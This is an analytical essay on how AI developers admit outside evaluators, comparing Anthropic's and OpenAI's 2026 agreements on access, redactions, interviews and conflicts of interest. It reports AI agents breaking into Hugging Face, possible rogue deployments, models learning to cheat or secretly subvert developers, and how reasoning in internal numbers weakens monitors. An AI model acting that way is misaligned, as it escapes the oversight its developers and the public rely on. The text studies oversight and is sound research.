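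Anthropic does not give evaluators access to customer data, legally privileged information, or the architecture of its models, meaning how it builds them internally. It fears leaks about architecture because the same evaluators may work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a risk assessment requires them, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

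METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has given up any veto over them. Anthropic can insist on redactions, but only within narrow categories it set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

The six also work apart from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who are helping Anthropic with other projects can't see their work. This reduces the chance of a leak, but the six can't ask colleagues outside the group about a puzzling result.

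METR is so far the only organisation with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluator:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the middle tier, they receive more information and publish without approval, although Anthropic can make redactions that they may dispute in public.
- In the top tier, they have employee-level access and publish on similar terms to the middle tier.

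SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Because of SecureBio's tier, Anthropic can veto publication of this review, which covers one of the gravest risks the company deals with. It makes sense to let Anthropic redact the review, since a careless sentence about biological weapons could help an attacker, but that is a poor reason to let it block publication altogether. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the current review.

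Faculty, an AI business that belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, is also working with Anthropic, and Hugging Face is in early talks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between what a company and its evaluators understand about the company's systems, and that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel isn't perfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or remove its examiner, whereas Anthropic picked METR and decides which tier each evaluator belongs in.

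### A report without its best evidence

The report METR published about Anthropic on 5 November came from an earlier project examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not from the six embedded evaluators. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the project began well before the embedding and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

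METR worked on its assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave it data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and said the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but that figure is also very uncertain.

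Access let METR include Anthropic's unreleased models in its own estimate of the speed-up. An outsider with only the public models would have had to rely on the company's account of how its newest models performed. Using Anthropic's own index of test results, METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times, compared with 1.7 times in Anthropic's technical report on a model called Haiku 5.5. METR says its figure is higher because it included unreleased models, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are statistically compatible.

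Through its access, METR also learned of informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little thought into such polls and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company.

METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other unpublished data. According to KSL, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR needed the unpublished material to make this criticism.

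But METR's readers can't check much of its argument. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR admits that the public must therefore trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

"We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. The argument is serious, and it describes a version of Coe and Vaynman's problem that a neutral inspector can't solve by being discreet, because the published report itself would leak the details. The public gets something closer to the green light on an information barrier, except that the result depends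 on an evaluator's judgement instead of a sealed computer that both sides have inspected.

Anthropic let METR publish a finding that made the company look as if it were accelerating while its chief executive called for a slowdown. This is some evidence that Anthropic does not suppress awkward conclusions. The evidence is weaker because the company was preparing to go public at the time, and investors may well have seen faster progress as good news.

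The October terms might have protected more of the evidence from redaction. Press accounts name customer data, privileged information and model architecture as the grounds for redaction, and an analysis of what is speeding up research need not contain any of them. But CNA says redactions cover "areas such as" these, so there may be others. Anthropic's announcement also gives information about computing power and training as examples of what the company can't share publicly. If the fixed categories include these, the embedded team's reports could have similar gaps.

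### OpenAI's four assessors

In September OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle is that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers commonly give software companies this time so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The case for waiting is weaker when a finding is about how a company manages its risks, since there may be nothing for an attacker to exploit.

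On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own terms. Depending on the assessment, the organisations receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with staff, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in its training.

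Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will test four claims: that training didn't reward such subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo may look only at agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information from them, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is bad for the company.

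This rule lets OpenAI protect its secrets (s in the earlier notation) but not avoid exposure (e). However, one passage can involve both. If a training method has taught a model to cheat, a description of the method is both a trade secret and the evidence. Apollo may at least explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

**Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, will have six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will work on site. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read selected tests, safety documents and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can request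 further access, which OpenAI may grant or refuse.

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Governments also approve ICRC delegates under the Geneva Conventions, so this isn't a defect in itself. OpenAI covers computing and equipment but doesn't pay Transluce.

Transluce controls the content of its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an embedded assessor learns. Transluce also cannot publish any results about internal-only models. Under that restriction, METR could not have published its November estimate of Anthropic's progress in the form it did, because the estimate used models that Anthropic had not released. The public would learn about a dangerous internal model only after OpenAI released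 it, if at all.

Transluce will give the unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board that is outside OpenAI's management. Transluce can also take complaints about access or redactions directly to the committee, much as the ICRC writes to a minister when a prison director won't listen. The committee may have more power over OpenAI than any outside reader would, but the public can't see whether the committee uses that power.

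**METR** will start by examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, the developer's software rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, which can also teach it to cheat. METR sets its own priorities within that run, and can query relevant checkpoints and read records of the model's attempts and of what OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second assessment.

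Goodfire will send researchers to OpenAI who study what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that this work is primarily for its own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps a developer debug its models is closer to a contractor than to a Red Cross delegate inspecting a prison.

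### What an employee may tell an assessor

A developer's staff know about experiments that nobody wrote up and warnings that managers ignored. Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it may suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

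Under a second restriction, Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team turned off a monitor for a week because it slowed down training. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, Apollo can report the gap, subject to redaction. If the records for that week fall outside the agreed period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refuses, readers will learn only that it declined to confirm something.

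There is a reasonable case for attestation, since employees can be mistaken or hold grudges, and a careful assessor would want to check their stories anyway. But Apollo needs the employer's confirmation, whereas an ICRC delegate asks the prisoner himself whether she may pass on what he told her. The equivalent in a prison would be to require the governor to confirm a complaint about his guards before anyone could repeat it.

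The rule about unapproved employees probably does more harm. Someone who comes forward uninvited is likely to know something that the approved staff don't know or won't say. If Apollo has to tell OpenAI before talking to an employee, the company presumably learns who wanted to talk. An employee worried about her job may then keep quiet, which a promise about redactions can't fix.

Anthropic's arrangement looks much better on this point, since the company tells its staff to treat METR's people as colleagues and nobody has reported an approved list. It is less clear whether their conversations are private. The METR team works on Anthropic's laptops and in its offices, so Anthropic could presumably find out who had written to them, and an employee with something damaging to report might prefer to meet them elsewhere.

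### The five prison questions

The ICRC's conditions of visit translate fairly well to an AI developer. An evaluator would want to examine every model and practice relevant to its question, enter every system that holds evidence, talk privately with staff of its own choosing, come back, and have a full list of models, training runs and incidents. The late 2026 agreements compare with these conditions as follows:

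| Agreement | Everything in scope | Every place | Private interviews | Return visits | Full list of what exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Most things, but not customer data, privileged information or architecture | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff can use | Staff encouraged to share; privacy unknown | Team has office space; end date unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Unknown | Unknown | Second review under way; wider access possible | Unknown |
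| OpenAI and Apollo | Agreed claims, models and periods | Selected code, data and records | Approved staff; OpenAI must know about others | Four months; later visits unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI and METR | One training run | Checkpoints and records of that run | Unknown | Second assessment provisionally agreed | Unknown |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models and selected tests | Selected records and documents | Pre-approved researchers only | Follow-up intended for early 2027 | Unknown |
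| OpenAI and Goodfire | Training runs and model internals; limits unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The entry on Transluce's interviews rests on Mother Jones, since Transluce's own announcement doesn't discuss them.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the ICRC's conditions. The reported exclusions are few, and two of them, customer data and legal advice, have little to do with whether a model is dangerous. The exclusion of architecture matters more, because architecture can affect how easily anyone can read a model's reasoning.

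The last column is the most worrying because, without a full list, a developer can leave a failed experiment or an embarrassing incident out of the folder it hands over, much as a captor can hide a prisoner. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and an assessor who may examine only one training run or a few selected tests could not verify the number.

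METR may be able to compile its own list at Anthropic, if the systems its staff can search include incident records and a register of models. No outside evaluator seems to have comparable freedom to search at OpenAI.

### Promised and delivered

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published proposals for how developers should treat embedded evaluators. It asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. In a proposal that month for testing unreleased models, it wrote that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

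Anthropic's terms meet most of this, though the privacy of interviews is still uncertain. OpenAI's terms do not, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

Critics mainly complain that Altman promised much more in September, when he said that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack, where staff talk to one another. She asked readers to imagine an employee with no Slack who may discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

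Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but agrees it doesn't meet the pledge. He points out that OpenAI tied its announcement to the White House Accord and didn't mention what Altman had said on 12 September. He suspects the company is retreating from the stronger promise and hopes he is wrong. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI controls much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms.

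In OpenAI's reply, Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. She also said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time.

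The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce, which agreed to OpenAI's terms and has no obvious reason to belittle them, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Raila's point about standards is only partly true. METR's proposals had been public for a month, and the AI Evaluator Forum had published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Neither binds developers, and the industry hasn't settled on either, but OpenAI could have built on them.

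A better defence of OpenAI's approach is that it starts small. The ICRC often does the same, and Anthropic had worked with METR on several document reviews before it gave the six evaluators their desks. A first phase that covers a single training run could similarly lead to broader access. But the ICRC insists on private interviews from the start.

Transluce's pilot should provide some evidence of how OpenAI responds when an assessor asks for more access. The six-week pilot starts in early December and should end in mid-January 2027. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, and it will describe its working conditions using AEF-1. If other assessors did the same, readers could compare one developer's refusals with another's. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment with broader access,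 but haven't settled the details.

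## How one evaluator can serve rival AI developers

By November 2026 METR had six people working inside Anthropic and an agreement to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Each company had to trust an organisation that was also learning its main competitor's secrets. ICRC delegates who visit camps on both sides of a front face a milder version of this problem, because information about conditions in a camp is of little military use to the enemy. An embedded evaluator may learn how a company trained its best model, and a competitor could use that knowledge within months.

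In the notation used earlier, sharing an evaluator raises p, because people from the same organisation go in and out of both companies. It also raises s, because a leak could go straight to the company best able to exploit it.

Giving each developer its own evaluator would avoid this, but few organisations can do the work. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website, excluding leadership, so six people is a big commitment. A shared evaluator can also hold every company to the same standard, as the ICRC did with the camps of the First World War.

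### The negotiations of October 2026

Dario Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had privately asked for significant control over what evaluators could publish. They were still asking for it on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, according to one source, and a week later the company announced that it would have no veto over METR's reports.

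Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information and did not seek to approve whole reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that stopped an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer also decides what counts as confidential, this clause gives it close to a veto over publication.

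The companies feared that evaluators' staff would take proprietary information to rivals. Apart from control over publication, one of the sources described two precautions under discussion. Developers' employees would watch the embedded teams, and an evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time.

An observer from the developer can stop an evaluator from photographing a document but not from remembering it. Her presence would also rule out private interviews, and few employees will criticise their managers in front of a colleague whose job is to watch. A sensible compromise would be for her to attend when evaluators read about a model's architecture but not when they talk to staff.

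The effect of the second precaution depends on whether it applies to people or to organisations. If it applied to organisations, METR could serve only one developer at a time. METR's list of posts shows that METR did not limit itself in this way. It published reviews of chapters of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Between those dates, it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which one of its employees had carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. A rule for individuals restricts the evaluator much less, but a ban on simultaneous work would still let someone finish work with Anthropic on Friday and start with OpenAI on Monday.

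### When the evidence is also a trade secret

Another source told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the developer regards as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model performs better when it does part of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of written words. The company's safety staff look for misbehaviour by reading the written reasoning, so they can now check less of what the model is doing. An evaluator would want to report this as a serious risk. But a competitor who read the report would learn that the technique works in a top model. That may be the most valuable fact about the technique, because the competitor can then spend money on copying it without fearing that it won't work.

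The evaluator could report that the company's monitors catch less than they used to, without giving the cause. Competitors might still guess the cause, and other readers couldn't check the claim. Managed access works at a fertiliser plant because inspectors can test for nerve agent while a shroud hides the recipe, but the AI company's recipe is itself what makes the model dangerous.

The overlap also affects how evaluators handle ordinary bad news. METR sorts companies' data into four categories and puts "internal incidents" in the most sensitive one, together with architecture, training processes and release dates. A developer has understandable reasons to want incidents kept confidential, but they may be what the public most needs to hear about.

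### How METR guards what it learns

METR described its precautions in a February 2026 post on confidentiality. It assigns information to one of six levels, from public to visible only to the project team. When a developer gives it an unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers on that evaluation can query the model or read its answers, and they work in their own secret copy of METR's code.

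Much of the policy deals with remarks that seem harmless. METR warns its staff against confirming that they don't have access to something. If they said no whenever it was true, people would soon take "I can't comment" to mean yes. Staff also avoid saying that no developer is close to some capability, since a listener might assume they had seen the unreleased models. They can also reveal confidential information through the name of a meeting on a room's booking screen, or by betting on a prediction market about something they know from work. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations.

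METR also restricts most logins to approved devices, limits which programs can run on its computers, and records activity on most of its systems to spot intruders.

These controls did not prevent two incidents, which METR (2026) disclosed on 31 August. In March a researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the application, and a flaw in the code disabled the login check without warning. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key, a password that lets software use a developer's models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so many credits that heavy use looked normal, and because the developer had provided the credits for free, so no bill arrived.

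In May hackers began a sustained campaign against METR's systems, possibly to get access to the most advanced models. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed its database to queries through a bug in a public website. The database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but someone had mistakenly put some sensitive model data in it. METR took the website's query tool offline when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found the bug and told METR. The hackers had tried the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or took any private data.

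Neither incident seems to have exposed a developer's secrets. But both began with a mistake by someone at METR, and the first came weeks after METR published the description of its precautions. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public websites from its internal systems. Those are sensible changes, but a small nonprofit now has to protect material from several of the world's most valuable companies. An attacker who can't break into a developer's systems may try its evaluator's instead.

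Locks and codenames also can't make an evaluator forget what she has learned. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who reviews several companies may pass on tacit knowledge without meaning to. For instance, an evaluator might ask one company an unusually good question because she has seen the answer at another.

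### Four rivals in one report

METR tried serving four rivals at once from February to March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its secrets METR could disclose, and METR combined the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that the companies' own AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make them hard to shut down.

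The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. They could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have left the project silently before approving its material, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew.

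METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This probably made it easier for four competitors to take part, but it also removed much of the benefit of a shared evaluator. Readers learn that the industry has a problem but not which company is handling it worst. Keeping teams separate has a similar drawback. If the METR staff at Anthropic can't talk to those at OpenAI, neither team can notice that one company's safeguards are far weaker than the other's.

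### Grading and securing access

One way to limit what an evaluator could leak is to give it only the access its question requires. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels:

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer tells it | Time |
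|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts, read answers and written reasoning, and use versions without some safeguards | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards, brief statements about internal test results | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also train the model further on its own data and see the probability of each word | How the developer ran its own tests and set up the model's tools | At least 20 working days |
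| AL3 (white-box) | Also see and change the model's internal activity | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days |

Word probabilities illustrate the benefit and risk of a higher level of access. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access might have to ask tens of thousands of times to measure this. With the probabilities, she can see at once how likely the model is to begin with "Sure" instead of "Sorry". But anyone who collects enough of these probabilities can work out the width of the model's internal layers, which developers usually keep secret.

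Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now, because existing safeguards would deal with most of the risk. The model can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators query it through a controlled connection. Accounts can expire automatically, logs can record which files evaluators open, and evaluators can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Other industries already use such safeguards. More ambitious tools, such as sealed computing environments that let evaluators run tests without seeing the model, are still too slow or awkward for routine use on large models.

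The levels describe the access developers might offer, but the access they actually give has often fallen short even of AL1. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations under the Code.

The evaluator also has to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its model to pass. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, an auditing institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Such a system has to protect each side's secrets from the other, like the jointly built devices for checking warheads.

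### How much access an audit needs

Developers and evaluators usually argue about how deeply an outsider may inspect a model. Goyal, Cen and Ho ask in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) whether an evaluator could make up for shallow access with more data or computing power. If so, the two sides could also negotiate over data and computing power.

The researchers describe an audit by three quantities. Access, ℓ, ranges from the model's final answer (ℓ = 0) through its word probabilities to its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the prompt and the answer. Data, n, is the number of questions or transcripts the auditor has. Compute, c, is the size of the auditor's detector, a small neural network trained to do the audit. For each combination of the three, the researchers trained detectors of various designs and recorded the best score, P(ℓ, n, c).

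Combinations with the same score form a level curve, like a contour line on a map. If deep access with little data lies on the same curve as shallow access with plenty of data, the auditor can substitute one for the other. If more data never raises the score, it can't make up for shallower access. P is a lower bound because someone might design a better detector.

In one experiment the detector had to tell when a language model was lying. The score is the chance that it finds a randomly chosen lie more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. These are the averages for four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters:

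| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer does slightly better than one with 30 times as many transcripts and no hidden layers. A developer that won't reveal any hidden layers can therefore make up most of the loss by handing over more transcripts, but the auditor needs both for the best result. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, although Mistral, one of the four models, was an exception. The detectors received only a 256-number summary of each layer, so a developer might be able to share the summary and keep the layer itself private.

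In other audits, the trade-off between asking more questions and looking inside the model was very different. When the task was to measure whether a simple model treated two groups differently, more questions helped much more than a look inside. In a third task, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's answer to a different question. An auditor who saw only the final answers could do no better than guess, however much data she had. More data therefore can't make up for limited access when the auditor suspects the developer of tampering with the evidence. Charnock and colleagues had argued more generally that one kind of access can't replace another, which seems too strong for the first two tasks but right for the third.

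Evaluators and developers have good reasons not to write these numbers into a contract. The lie detectors were trained on models instructed to deceive. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 on that kind of lie to 0.67 on new kinds, and extra transcripts often made them worse on the new kinds. The other two experiments used tiny models built for the purpose. Goyal and colleagues also didn't test access to documents, logs or staff, which an evaluator needs to find out what a company did. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had more transcripts than they could read but could not query the main model involved.

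### Who chooses, pays and approves the evaluator

An evaluator that keeps every secret can still be too friendly to the companies it serves. METR takes no fees from developers, its founder wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name elizabethbarnes. It is funded by foundations, individual donors and the British government's AI Security Institute, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million. It also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office, which enforces EU rules on the same developers. That might worry a developer, just as an armed group would worry if the ICRC advised prosecutors.

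The $600,000 in stolen credits gives some idea of how much METR's free access to developers' models can be worth, and a developer could withdraw that access at any time.

Apollo Research prefers to charge for its evaluations. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for a fair market price, never accepts payment that depends on the result, and removes staff with a financial interest in a company from work on that company. Fees let an evaluator grow without relying on wealthy donors, who may have their own views or investments. But even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, an evaluator that writes a harsh report may lose the next contract.

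More than 200 researchers have signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a September 2026 open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum. It allows evaluators to charge fees that don't depend on their findings, but says developers should not own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them. Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, but Faculty's owner, Accenture, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help corporate clients adopt Claude. Faculty may well do honest work, but it doesn't seem to meet the letter's standard.

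Developers also influence who evaluates them. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of an evaluator's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A developer could use this to turn away a well-known critic, or a former employee who knows where to look. Evaluators could discourage this by publishing how many people each developer rejects.

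Evaluators may also be thinking about their next job. METR's founder writes that the organization has to compete directly with AI companies for staff. An evaluator who hopes to join OpenAI has a reason not to annoy it, and one who joins a competitor takes what she knows with her. For a year after senior bank examiners leave the regulator, American law bars them from taking a job at a bank they recently supervised. Accounts of the AI agreements mention no comparable rule, although Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners.

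The most direct evidence that dependence affects an evaluator's work comes from METR. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR said that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced the project's design and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood disclosed that they had changed the tone and emphasis of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their conclusions but said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. METR takes no money from developers and still felt this pressure, which suggests that control over access matters more than who pays.

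### Taking the choice away from the developer

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals in which the government licenses private auditors but lets each developer choose and pay one. Auditors would then compete for customers who want to pass. A licence sets a minimum standard, but a developer can still look for the most lenient firm that meets it.

A third party could assign the evaluators instead. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, provides good evidence for this. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the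 factories polluted less. But Gujarat had many auditors and a simple quantity to measure. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, so there may be few to choose from at random, especially if each is allowed to serve only one developer at a time.

Developers could also pay into a pooled fund distributed by an independent board. No evaluator would then lose income by upsetting a particular company. The companies could still stop contributing if they disliked the reports, and METR's experience suggests that evaluators who don't depend on developers' money still need developers to give them access.

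Public bodies are a third option. Government evaluators don't depend on developers for business, and Britain's AI Security Institute already tests unreleased models. But official status doesn't guarantee enough time, since the institute too had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A government may also want its own country's companies to win, or want their models for its armed forces. Even if an American agency served OpenAI and Anthropic fairly, a Chinese developer could still find it unacceptable, given what happened when UNSCOM relied on governments hostile to Iraq.

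The AI Frontiers essay favors mandatory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. This gives the insurer a better incentive than an auditor who collects the same fee either way. Insurance works less well for the worst disasters, since an insurer can't lose more than it has. The insurer would also need much the same access to a developer's secrets as any other evaluator.

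The open letter asks developers to admit several evaluators at once and let them publish their disagreements. A developer would find it harder to influence all of them, but more people would know its secrets. If each of four evaluators had an independent 5 per cent chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 19 per cent. Under all of these arrangements, a developer can still keep evaluators out unless a law requires it to give them access.

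## Why AI developers agree to inspection, and what law adds

Few laws require developers to give evaluators access, so the agreements of late 2026 depended mainly on what Anthropic and OpenAI hoped to gain from them. Both companies have publicly given their reasons, which can be partly checked against the order of events, although that order can't show what the executives were thinking.

### From June to September

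Anthropic was already asking for outside tests before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In June its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move slowly. According to The Decoder, he wanted qualified third parties to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. Under his proposal, a government agency could block a dangerous model or pull it from the market. He cited the inspection of new aircraft as an example.

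The same month, Donald Trump signed an order on federal reviews of advanced models. Anthropic called it "an important step", and OpenAI and Google said much the same (Fortune, 2026). The companies risked little by praising the order, because the reviews were voluntary. Officials finished the framework by 1 August, but several of the companies hadn't seen its details by the day the White House was due to brief them, according to Semafor.

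The break-in changed what the companies were prepared to offer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet. He acknowledged that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic and promised to admit evaluators whether or not other companies did.

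Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised the same. By 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum had cited posts by five company leaders in its open letter on embedded evaluators: Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Musk's entire post was "Dario is right", as quoted in Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

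Anthropic gave its evaluators much more freedom than OpenAI did, even though OpenAI's agents had done the damage in the break-in, so alarm at the break-in doesn't explain the difference. Evidence from two companies is weak, but it suggests that Anthropic expected to gain more from inspection or had less to fear.

### Reasons the companies give

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead, so it wants proof that its rivals are slowing too. It can hardly ask them to admit evaluators if it refuses to do so itself. By this reasoning, Anthropic admitted METR partly to get evaluators into other companies, much as a state might open its own missile plants to get inspectors into its enemy's.

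Companies also agree to inspection because they can't prove their safety claims without publishing things they want to hide. In its October announcement, Anthropic said it wanted public accountability but could not share everything relevant, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can read the material and publish their conclusions. According to ITPro, OpenAI similarly said that public reports would give people a clearer view of how developers manage risk, and that assessors might uncover failures it had not anticipated.

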